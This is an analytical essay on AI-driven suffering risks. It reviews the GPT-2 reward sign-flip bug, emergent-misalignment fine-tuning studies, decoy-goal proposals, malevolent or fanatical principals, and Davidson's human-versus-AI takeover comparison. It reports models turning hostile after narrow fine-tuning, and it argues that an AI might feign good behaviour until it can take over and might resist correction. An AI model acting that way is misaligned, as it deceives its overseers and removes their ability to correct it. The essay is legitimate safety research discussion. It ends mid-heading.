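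OpenAI called the result "maximally bad output", but it was bad only by the standard of *r*, which judged continuations about 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and was very far from a complete account of human values. The bug still shows that reversing a system's goal can leave its abilities intact. The rule against explicit text made things worse, because the reversed goal rewarded such text.

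In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion of the incident, one commenter estimated a chance of under one in a million that a similar mistake would kill everybody before anyone noticed. The estimate was for an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on a reversed objective. The commenter argued that such an AI would most likely fail to learn anything, and that if it did learn, people could switch it off before it was clever enough to stop them. Another participant thought even one in a million was too high to ignore, given that the bug had already occurred once at a major AI company.

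The lower estimate doesn't cover a system that is already capable when someone gives it a goal. The commenter accepted that a sign error could be dangerous in that case, but doubted that developers would build advanced AI that way. GPT-2 is a partial counterexample. It had learned to write English from web pages before it received any reward from people, which is why it could still write so fluently when the reward was reversed. Developers still generally train language models on a large body of text first and shape their behaviour afterwards.

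### Hostility from narrow training

Later experiments produced hostile behaviour without any sign error. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, which means they trained a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In these examples, users asked for help with Python code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without warning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. They did not find it when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as the code itself.

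Other kinds of data have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. The models answered 168 prompts on other subjects, eight times each, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers respectively were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

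A popular explanation is that language models learn to imitate many characters, or personas, from the text they are first trained on. If fine-tuning rewards a few malicious acts, the model may start to act like the sort of character who would commit them and take on that character's other traits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four other models and found that changing the strength of a single feature could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and could also return a misaligned model almost to normal. A search for web pages that would activate such features found stories about villains and domination.

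Attempts to prevent the effect have had mixed results. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training on code. For GPT-4.1, the rate with this format was 31.2%. Even training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the insecure code didn't remove this hidden misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to intervene earlier by changing what models read about AI in their initial training. All four of its models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, including the model that had seen extra examples of aligned AI.

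### How far hostile answers are from a goal

To cause an s-risk on purpose, an AI would need to pursue suffering through long plans, in many different situations, and for a very long time. The models in these experiments do not do this. They give harmful answers to some questions but not others, and the same model often answers the same question differently when asked again.

Models fine-tuned on harmful data don't have a consistent picture of themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the model Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets, then asked each version whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of trials. The versions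 trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet when asked each of 350 questions ten times, these three versions gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

The researchers also showed each version one of its own answers next to an alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to write. The insecure-code version picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. A preliminary look inside the models suggests that they represent harmful behaviour and their assessment of themselves almost independently, which would be a simpler explanation than the model hiding its intentions.

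Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is a stable phenomenon. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a few good examples were enough to make misaligned models behave well again, but this was largely due to differences in answer length in the training data. With the lengths equalized, the models went back and forth between misalignment and alignment as the training data changed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct, and proposes an experiment to distinguish this from a shift towards a harmful character. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall scores can misbehave in very different ways. They warn that common tests can also fail to distinguish misalignment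 from a loss of ability.

These results still matter for s-risks, because a more capable AI might have similar tendencies in a more stable form. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives priority to traits such as sadism and spite for this reason, and the organisation would prefer misaligned AIs to be indifferent rather than malicious. But *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the same organisation, acknowledges that superintelligent AIs might have personas quite unlike human ones. Heavy optimization might also produce certain tendencies whatever persona an AI started with. If so, today's experiments would reveal little about the AIs that could cause an s-risk.

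### Keeping away from the worst goals

Whatever values a language model has are spread across billions of numbers rather than stored as a formula with a plus sign in front, so changing one number would not turn the model into its moral opposite. This makes the cosmic-ray version of SignFlip implausible for such systems. The training code can still contain a sign error, as it did in 2019, and the experiments with persona features show that a single internal change can affect behaviour broadly, but neither comes close to reversing an accurate and complete V.

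Developers can also check for errors. Tomasik mentions memory that corrects flipped bits, sanity checks, and independent teams that each specify the AI's goal. These would help against SignFlip but not much against MisconfiguredMinds, where the software might work exactly as its designers intended and the mistake would be in the definition of happiness it uses.

Near-miss AIs might also be less bad than the extreme case suggests. Tomasik notes that the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid creating minds in the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate torture if it found that useful. Other near-miss AIs might misunderstand sentience and create much less of it than an aligned AI would. He has no firm opinion on whether near misses are the greater danger overall, but he thinks SignFlip and similar but more realistic scenarios might be bad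 enough to make them so, even at very low probabilities.

One proposed remedy is to build AIs whose goals are far from the worst ones. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky last updated in 2017, defines a hyperexistential risk as one whose outcome is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If an AI is built to maximize a specification of human values, flipping one sign would make it minimize them instead. Anyone who wants to threaten the AI could also use that specification to find the most effective threat.

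Yudkowsky considers adding a decoy W to the AI's goal V, so that it maximizes U = V + W. Under W, the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string on it. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. But a properly working AI would realize that nobody would make such papers if its goal didn't single them out, so it would have a reason to remove W when it designed its successor. W could instead penalize a harmless event that happens occasionally anyway, but it would have to be weighted carefully so that the AI didn't neglect V to prevent the event.

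His preferred solution is to leave the worst outcomes out of an early AI's goals. The AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid any large effect on the world that its operators had not approved. If it learned from labelled examples, the labellers would give death and fates worse than death the same label. Suppose that V gives a flourishing world a score of 10, an empty one 0 and a world of torment −1,000. Reversing V makes torment the best outcome, with a score of 1,000. If the labellers had instead given emptiness and torment the same score of −1, both would score 1 after a reversal. The AI would then have no reason to prefer torment, and killing everyone is usually simpler than tormenting them.

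The drawback, as one reader of the Arbital page points out, is that even an AI that works properly would have no preference between extinction and something worse, such as torment, if it ever had to choose. Another reader finds it hard to imagine a way of learning what people value that doesn't reveal just as much about what they dislike. This problem is especially difficult with language models, because they learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of cruelty. A developer can leave torment out of the labels, but the model will probably have learned about it already.

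## AI that obeys people: whose values, and what they permit

Even if developers avoid both indifference and near misses, and their AI does exactly what its principal wants, the outcome depends on what the principal wants. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the EA Forum, remarks that an AI aligned with Stalin probably wouldn't bring about utopia.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research often leaves "values" undefined and hardly addresses whose values it means. One popular answer is *pluralistic alignment*, which tries to reflect the variety of people's values. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that evolution and culture shaped those values for short-term survival and tribal cohesion, rather than for large societies with powerful technology. Including more people can balance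 out individual quirks, but it can't remove a flaw that nearly all of them share.

### Four kinds of principal

The principal could be one ruler, a small group, a broad public, or a public that has thought about its values for a long time.

With one ruler, everything depends on a single person's character. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people would use great power to torment others, and that rulers are no worse than anyone else. There is then a 1% chance that a tormentor controls everything. If a broad public instead divided the same resources equally and let everyone do as they liked, tormentors would be certain to control 1% of the resources. If suffering is proportional to the resources tormentors control, expected suffering is the same in both cases. But the probability of an s-risk is 1% under the ruler and close to 100% under the public, because 1% of the resources would still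 be enough to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

A public doesn't have to let everyone do whatever they want, though. If it makes laws by majority vote and enforces them everywhere, the other 99% can forbid torment. That makes a broad public much safer than a single ruler when only a minority wants to be cruel. Majority rule doesn't help when the majority accepts the cruelty or doesn't see it as cruelty.

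In a small group, decision rules can matter more than the number of members. Suppose a group has ten members and each has a 5% chance of being a tormentor. If each member controls a separate territory, there is a 40% chance that at least one territory belongs to a tormentor. If every major decision requires unanimous consent, all ten would have to be tormentors, which has about a one in ten trillion chance. Both figures assume the members' characters are independent, which is unrealistic for a dictator's inner circle because the dictator chose its members.

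Some philosophers hope for a *long reflection*, in which humanity would deliberate carefully before doing anything irreversible. This could correct factual mistakes, such as a false belief that digital minds can't suffer, and might lead people to notice that they treat pigs in ways they would never treat dogs. But *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, by David Althaus, gives reasons to doubt that reflection would remove malevolence or fanaticism. Someone who enjoys hurting people isn't making a factual mistake. Fanatics often hold false beliefs, but Althaus thinks at least some would consider giving them up the greatest possible evil, and would instead use AI to make reality fit those beliefs.

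A long reflection can also help only if it takes place, and fanatics who are certain they are right see no need for one. DiGiovanni adds that if people start settling space before they have finished reflecting, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard to act together on their conclusions.

### Minds that people overlook

Much of the suffering in a human-directed future might come from people who don't intend it. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery. Apart from punishments, slaveholders mostly did not aim to cause suffering, but they permitted it because they gave little moral consideration to the people they enslaved. The owners of digital workers might permit suffering for the same reason.

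*How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) points out that copying an artificial mind could take very few resources, so if one can suffer, there could soon be trillions that do. In the paper's example, a chatbot like ChatGPT is sentient and suffers a little in every conversation about an unpleasant subject, which would already add up to an enormous amount of suffering. The paper suggests that the suffering of digital minds could exceed the suffering from factory farming by many orders of magnitude.

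Even conscientious owners might not know that their AI workers were suffering. Scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, and on some readings, most of the leading theories imply that a network of fewer than ten units is conscious. Behaviour isn't a reliable guide either, because an engineer can build a system that shows a supposed sign of consciousness without the property it is meant to detect. *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* concludes that science is unlikely to resolve this uncertainty soon.

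Opinions about digital minds already differ sharply. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally by around 2035. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, says there is "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* states that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain, according to *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026). Suleyman and the Pope may be right about current systems. The long-term danger is that people will apply the same judgment to very different systems later, when it may be false and a great deal of profit may depend on it.

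There is no comparable scientific excuse for neglecting animals. The Center for Reducing Suffering reports that AI governance systematically excludes their interests. It rarely mentions animals, and when it does, it usually treats them as resources for humans or as parts of an ecosystem.

### Mistreating an AI to align it

Making an AI obedient could itself cause harm. The philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* with a story about Emma, a *whole-brain emulation* (a computer system that reproduces the causal structure of a brain). In the story, a company called OpenMind creates her in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. By the time she can think coherently, there is strong evidence that she is conscious.

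OpenMind then sets out to align her. It places her in virtual worlds and tricks her into thinking she has escaped and can copy herself or exterminate her enemies. Whenever she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. An automated process makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. The engineers put her through betrayal and bereavement to check whether her goals survive. For office work, they keep resetting her to a state in which she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation.

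Emma runs much faster than a biological brain, so one stage of this treatment lasts about 10 million years for her but less than two calendar years. Copies of her then go through about 10 billion subjective years of further tests, more than all the people alive today live through in a year, combined.

Bradley and Saad argue that treating a human like this would be deeply wrong, and that it is plausibly wrong to treat Emma this way too, because she is conscious and at least as mentally capable as a normal adult. They identify ten wrongs that a developer would have to avoid, including wrongfully destroying AI systems, systematically deceiving them and making them suffer. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning AI systems that merit moral consideration, and that people should delay developing such systems until they have resolved these problems.

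This argument is strongest for an emulation like Emma, because she would inherit human reactions to fear and loneliness. A system descended from language models might not have these reactions, and erasing its memory might not harm it. Bradley and Saad also apply their challenges to such systems, but they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely, and they don't present Emma's life as a forecast. Some of the wrongs also needn't cause suffering, which matters for s-risks. If Emma never discovers that her vacation was fictional, the deception may wrong her without adding to her suffering.

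The argument also counts against misaligned AI. An AI that later escapes may have gone through the same training, and a misaligned AI in charge of a galaxy would need to keep its own subordinates loyal, probably with fewer scruples. Under human control, though, people could decide not to create such minds at all. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* argues that the ethical case for waiting until people know how to treat them decently is strong, and that this could be done without a complete ban.

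### Wild nature and faithful simulations

People might also create suffering as a by-product of something they value. Many value undisturbed nature for its own sake. If they terraformed other planets or sent microbes to them, animals might eventually evolve there and suffer from hunger, disease and predators, as they do on Earth. DiGiovanni suggests that each such planet would on average repeat the suffering of Earth's whole evolutionary history. He thinks the incentives for spreading life this way might be fairly weak. But people who value wild nature wouldn't accept happy digital minds as a substitute, and an AI that served them would have no reason to insist on the substitute.

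Something similar could happen with simulations. Bostrom's 2003 essay considers whether advanced civilisations would simulate their own ancestors. An indifferent AI would simulate the past to learn something, so it would have a reason to leave out any detail that didn't affect the answer. A person might want the re-creation itself, and could regard a version without real fear and pain as a fake. Nobody knows how common this attitude would be. Most visitors to a simulated savannah would probably be satisfied with an antelope that looked frightened, which might not require simulating a mind.

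### Punishment and fanaticism

Few people want suffering in general, but many believe that wrongdoers deserve it, beyond what would deter or reform them. DiGiovanni notes that this desire for retribution has been common throughout history and doubts that this is accidental, so he expects it to last unless people argue against it. Hostility towards outsiders could strengthen it.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that measured support for eternal punishment. It counted only respondents who met three conditions. They agreed that if there is no hell, people ought to build one where the wicked would suffer terribly for eternity. They also chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. Between 11% and 14% of respondents met all three conditions in the United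 States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

One percent of humanity is about 80 million people. If a ruler uploaded their minds to computers and punished them for a billion years, they would together endure as many years of torment as a population the size of today's would live through in ten million years.

The survey doesn't show that a fifth of any country would build such a place. With at least six countries in the sample, there were at most about 180 respondents per country on average, so each rate could easily be wrong by five percentage points. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up or watch anyone suffer. Still, the three conditions make it unlikely that many people gave this answer by accident. The people who gave it were a minority in all six countries, so majority rule would stop them, but a ruler or one of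 several powers that divided up space could share their views.

The essay defines "fanaticism" as combining absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means necessary. It classifies fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. It describes many of its classifications as uncertain. One commenter objected that dangerous ideologies can also seem rational and benevolent, and mentioned the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers.

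The essay suggests that the worst futures might come from fanatics with obedient AI rather than from misaligned AI. It argues that as technology improves, less harm happens by accident, as with the decline in deaths from starvation and infectious disease, and the remaining harm depends increasingly on what powerful people want. This may be right about the worst futures, but it underrates harmful side effects such as factory farming, which modern technology made possible.

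### Malevolent rulers

Some people want others to suffer whether they deserve it or not. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolence using four traits that psychologists call the *Dark Tetrad*:

- *Machiavellianism*, which involves manipulating people and a lack of concern for morality
- *narcissism*, an inflated sense of one's own importance
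- *psychopathy*, which includes callousness and a lack of guilt
- *sadism*, or pleasure in other people's pain

These traits tend to occur together. They exist on a continuum, and mild forms of some are common, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned about the few people with very high levels.

Their main evidence is historical. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao took pleasure in watching torture. After the attempt to assassinate him failed in 1944, Hitler had the plotters put to death in agony while a camera recorded it. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film and watched it again and again. Althaus and Baumann also cite studies suggesting that people with malevolent traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Such people often crave power, and manipulation can help them get it.

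It is harder to show that the traits caused the atrocities. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extreme ideology may matter more, and that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. They reply that leaders who seemed more benevolent, such as Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev, pursued much better policies under fairly autocratic systems. They also cite Gallagher and Allen (2014), who found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. Even so, they call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risk factors, such as war and political extremism, "fairly weak".

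Screening candidates for power wouldn't be easy. Most tests for these traits are interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie in them. Researchers often study psychopaths in prison, but the most dangerous ones have enough self-control to stay out and may seem selfless in public. *What is malevolence* adds that people with dark traits can have moral convictions, so a sincere belief in a cause doesn't rule those traits out.

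Dictators so far have been mortal and have needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom might refuse an order. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned AI and the ability to upload his mind, which would make him immortal. If he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him. Alignment research would make this future more likely, because it would give him an AI he could trust.

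### Locking in present values

Lock-in can happen without a dictator. *How to make the future better* describes how one country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority by claiming unowned resources in the solar system. It could obtain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and outgrow everyone else without fighting a war. The ordinary opinions of its citizens or shareholders might then determine most of what happens.

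Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argue that policymakers have largely overlooked this kind of danger. Jonathan Leighton runs the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, and he and David Veldran announced the paper in July 2026. They divide the risks of suffering from AI into three categories:

- *Human misuse of AI* includes repressive surveillance, autonomous weapons, more intensive factory farming, and AI systems that suffer as a by-product of other goals.
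- *Uncontrolled misaligned AI* includes AI that exploits humans as resources, causes suffering as a side effect, or inflicts it to make people comply.
- *Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values* includes AI that locks in the status quo, expands factory farming or wild-animal suffering, or creates many more lives with severe, chronic suffering.

They emphasize the last of these. An AI might learn today's values correctly and then act on them without further human control. In their view this wouldn't be "genuine moral alignment", because the AI could preserve and amplify present moral blind spots. If someone had built such an AI in 1800 and given it the prevailing values of a slaveholding society, it might have defended slavery ever since.

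Their third category is hard to classify as either misaligned or human-directed AI, because the AI's values come from people, but people can no longer change them. An AI that takes orders can stop when its principal changes their mind, but one that faithfully carries out an old set of values might treat that change as a mistake. Leighton and Veldran therefore recommend responsible human control. They also recommend making the prevention of suffering a priority in AI governance and assessing how AI systems affect suffering. But human control helps only if the people in charge are likely to improve. If they are malevolent, an AI that stopped obeying them and followed average human values would be safer.

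The claim that this danger is overlooked is more convincing for policy than for s-risk research. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* likewise finds that suffering has received comparatively little attention in AI governance. But DiGiovanni had already warned that AI with ordinary human values might neglect digital minds or spread sentient life without preventing the suffering in it. The categories of misuse and flawed values also overlap, since both include factory farming and the suffering of AI systems. Some scenarios listed as misuse, such as addictive products and workplace surveillance, are serious but fall far short of an s-risk.

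### The case for human control

Despite all these routes to suffering, human control could still greatly reduce it. Humans have empathy, which an indifferent optimizer lacks. Large-scale deliberate cruelty requires someone who wants it, and most people don't. DiGiovanni acknowledges that most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future for purposes other than causing suffering, which is a general reason to expect s-risks to be very improbable.

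Even weak concern for others can make a large difference. Suppose painless workers cost 1% more than workers that suffer. An AI indifferent to suffering would always choose the cheaper ones. People willing to give up 2% of their wealth to prevent suffering would pay for the painless ones, and in a rich civilisation that would be a trivial sacrifice. If technology reduced the extra cost to 0.01%, even very selfish people might pay it.

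Over time, people have also included more kinds of beings in what philosophers call the *moral circle*, and DiGiovanni cites long-term improvements in health and life satisfaction. Meat, milk and eggs grown from cells could remove the demand for animal farming. Digital minds might be more productive than biological ones, and their designers could make them happy. In the data from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, democracies, where the principal is closest to a broad public, account for less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800.

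There is also suffering that no one causes. The Milky Way may contain billions of planets that could sustain life. If animals live on some of them, an AI that gave suffering no weight would never set out to help them, but people might. DiGiovanni suggests that humans may care little about wild animals partly because they can't do much to help. If so, better technology could make them care more.

This last argument is weaker than it appears. A paperclip maximizer that mined those planets would end the animals' suffering by killing them, while people who valued untouched nature might protect the planets and leave the animals to suffer. Human control is better here only if people want to help wild animals more than they want to leave nature alone, or if an indifferent AI would pass by inhabited planets that people would visit. Caring about others can also be a weakness, because an enemy can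 threaten to harm them.

Factory farming is the best available test of the rest of the case, since it shows what people with ordinary empathy do when suffering makes something cheaper. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. The human population roughly doubled, so the number per person rose from about three to nine. Philosophers and activists made the case for animals throughout those decades, and people became richer, but the main effect of greater wealth was that people could afford more meat. The low share of deaths attributed to democracies doesn't count against this, because the figures exclude animals.

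Defenders of human control can reply, in line with West's argument about laziness, that factory farming might disappear once good substitutes cost less. That prediction is reasonable, but it relies on technology rather than empathy, and lower costs would sway an indifferent AI just as well. Empathy makes a difference only when the painless method costs somewhat more, and so far most consumers haven't been willing to pay much extra to reduce chickens' suffering. A digital mind that could plead its own case might get more sympathy, unless its owner had trained it not to complain.

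How much suffering neglect would cause therefore depends heavily on engineering. DiGiovanni thinks that if it is very easy to design digital workers that don't suffer, an s-risk from their exploitation is unlikely by default. If it is difficult, some people may not make the effort. Such workers would not prevent suffering caused by retribution or sadism, because people with those motives want others to suffer, and wealth would make it easier for them to inflict suffering. Althaus expects abundance to make disagreements about jobs and prices matter less and those about ultimate values matter more.

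## Would a human takeover or an AI takeover cause more suffering?

If a single power seizes control of the world, it could be a misaligned AI or a person with an obedient one. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares how bad each would be. The research organisation Forethought released the note in January 2025 and updated it in May. Davidson describes it as rough and says only that he is "leaning towards" thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

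### Davidson's argument

Davidson expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness during their lives. But developers train language models with human feedback, which rewards answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. They can also monitor a model, including its thinking, far more closely than a society can monitor its members. Davidson thinks this explains why current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people.

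Davidson admits that future systems may be less kind. Developers are running out of internet text, so they may do much more of their training in automated environments, where a computer scores the AI's work on tasks such as programming. This could teach an AI to make progress minute by minute and to avoid anything that isn't strictly necessary for the task. Davidson thinks that such an AI might "waste large parts of the future" if it took over. He still expects it to care somewhat about people, because some of its training would reward kindness. He also expects it to create a lot of value.

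But whoever takes over probably won't be average. An AI takeover would suggest that the developers' alignment methods had failed, so the AI's values would probably be worse than people had expected. A human takeover would probably put a self-obsessed, manipulative person in charge, a worry that also motivates research on malevolent rulers. Davidson notes that such people often behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and that a ruler with no rivals and very advanced technology would have less reason to. This wouldn't apply to sadists, who hurt others because they enjoy it.

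For s-risks, the most important part of the argument is about motives. People sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge. Davidson argues that an AI with alien values wouldn't, and that developers will try not to encourage such traits. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter adds spite, envy, religious dogma and the defence of hierarchies to these human motives and, like DiGiovanni, thinks that most AIs would have no reason to aim at suffering.

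Davidson also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI would, such as when responding to threats, and he calls this "a very big deal". But he concedes that a person who followed AI advice could do equally well. Anyone who had used AI to conquer the world would have plenty of such advice, so this part of the argument applies only to rulers who ignore it.

The original post, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, compared a random person with human-level AI. The May version makes a more ambitious comparison, between people and future AI systems in general. Developers may struggle to tell whether an AI much smarter than they are is behaving well or only appears to be. Davidson hopes they can solve this by using each generation of AI to help monitor the next.

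### How selection can reverse the order

Davidson uses a graph to show how AIs could be better than people on average, and yet the AIs that take over could be worse than the people who do. His graph has no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a score measures how good someone's values are by human standards. People's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. AIs have a higher average of 1 but a standard deviation of 3, because people know much less about what values future AIs will have. Suppose also that only people and AIs who score below −1 take over.

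If μ is the average of a group and σ is its standard deviation, the average score of its members below a threshold *t* is

**μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (t − μ) / σ**

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. For people, z is −1 and the formula gives 0 − 1 × 0.242/0.159, or about −1.5. For AIs, z is about −0.67 and the formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.319/0.252, or about −2.8.

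| Illustrative figures | People | AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3 |
| Share who score below −1 and take over | 16% | 25% |
| Average score of those who take over | −1.5 | −2.8 |

The AIs are better on average, but the ones that take over are worse than the people who do, because the AIs' scores are more spread out and more of them fall far below the threshold. With the averages unchanged, this happens whenever the AIs' standard deviation is above about 1.24, so it doesn't require a standard deviation of 3.

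The result also depends on people being fairly similar to each other. Davidson gives reasons to think they are, since most people like happiness, games, love and friendship, but he also says that humans vary massively in how moral they are. If people's scores also had a standard deviation of 3, those who took over would average about −3.1, slightly worse than the AIs.

### Disobedience and bad values

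Davidson doesn't think a threshold for values is quite the right way to model a takeover, because someone with excellent goals could also want to rule the world to achieve them. People and AIs refrain from taking over mainly because they are willing to cooperate, obey the law and respect other people's freedom, and in an AI's case because it is *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training for obedience had failed, but only moderate evidence that training for good values had failed too.

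The example can include this distinction. Suppose that the least obedient 16% of people and 25% of AIs take over, and that the correlation between obedience and good values is *r* in both groups. If both traits follow bell curves, the average values score of those who take over is −1.5*r* for people and 1 − 3.8*r* for AIs. When *r* is 1, obedience and good values always go together, and the results match the table. When *r* is 0, those who take over have the same values on average as the rest of their group, so the AIs keep their original advantage. The AIs that take over have a higher average score than the people whenever *r* is below about 0.44.

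The correlation may differ between people and AIs. A person who seizes the world for himself is probably also unkind, while an AI might have learned kindness without learning to accept correction. If *r* is 1 for people, AIs do better than people as long as their own correlation is below about two thirds. Nobody has measured this correlation for AIs capable of taking over.

A commenter with the username evhub objects that Davidson's argument holds if alignment is easy but fails if it is hard, and expects alignment to become harder as developers rely more on reinforcement learning that rewards results. Davidson asked whether harder alignment would only make an AI takeover more likely, which wasn't his subject, or would also make the takeover worse. Evhub replied that it would do both. In the example, harder alignment would put more AIs in power and also lower their average score, so their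 initial advantage could disappear.

Another commenter doubts that good behaviour in training shows anything about a very capable AI's goals. Even a paperclip maximizer, the commenter argues, would be as nice as possible until it could take over, because this would earn it high rewards and keep its makers happy. A takeover should therefore hardly change people's beliefs about the AI's values, because they should already have expected those values to be bad. The commenter also guesses that goals exactly opposed to human values are about as likely as aligned ones, and that both are rare. If so, the small chance that an AI turns out to be good by luck comes with a similar chance of something like SignFlip.

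### Wasting the future and filling it with suffering

The scores in Davidson's graph represent how well a ruler would use the *cosmic endowment*, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation could ever reach. Suffering needs a separate scale. An AI that painlessly turned every galaxy into paperclips would waste the entire endowment without adding any suffering. If a human ruler gave 99% of the endowment to happy people and used the remaining 1% to punish his enemies, very little would be wasted, but the outcome would still be an s-risk.

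Suppose each percent of the endowment counts as +1 if it supports happy lives, −1 if it supports torment and 0 if it consists of paperclips. The AI then scores 0 and the human ruler scores 98. The ruler is better for maximizing total value, but the AI is better for minimizing suffering. The selection calculation doesn't show which kind of takeover causes more suffering, because a ruler who scores −2.8 in it could either waste everything or torment people.

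Much of the debate is about wasted value rather than suffering. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that an AI takeover would leave humans disempowered and probably make the future much less good, even if nobody died. One reader of Davidson's post found his arguments reasonable but still concluded that a human takeover would be better in expectation. That reader could consistently also think that a human takeover would cause more suffering.

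Some objections to Davidson support his view when the question is suffering. One commenter argues that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead. The commenter adds that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people, such as wanting unconditional love or wanting everyone "cowering in fear". Another participant replies that a dictator with absolute power could replace people with AIs that were funnier, friendlier and more attractive. If the first commenter is right, humanity is more likely to survive a human takeover and might eventually recover. But a ruler who wanted people to cower would also have a reason to keep them alive and afraid.

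The objection that AIs often learn goals their trainers did not intend can be reversed in a similar way. One example in the discussion is a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify rulers. The commenter who raised the objection expects the accidental goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe in human terms. An AI with such a goal would probably do nothing that people value, but it would be an indifferent optimizer rather than a cruel one.

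Whether a human or an AI takeover would cause more suffering depends on a few small probabilities. Suppose that deliberate torment would cause 1,000 units of suffering. A human ruler with no interest in torment would cause 1 unit as a side effect, and a similarly indifferent AI would cause 10 because it wouldn't give up anything to prevent suffering. If 5% of the people who take over are tormentors and 0.5% of the AIs are, expected suffering is about 51 units after a human takeover and 15 after an AI takeover. If 5% of the AIs are tormentors too, the AI figure rises to about 60, which is higher than the human one. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a small chance of a hostile AI can add more to expected suffering than the side effects of indifferent AIs.

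### Would the AI's values be alien?

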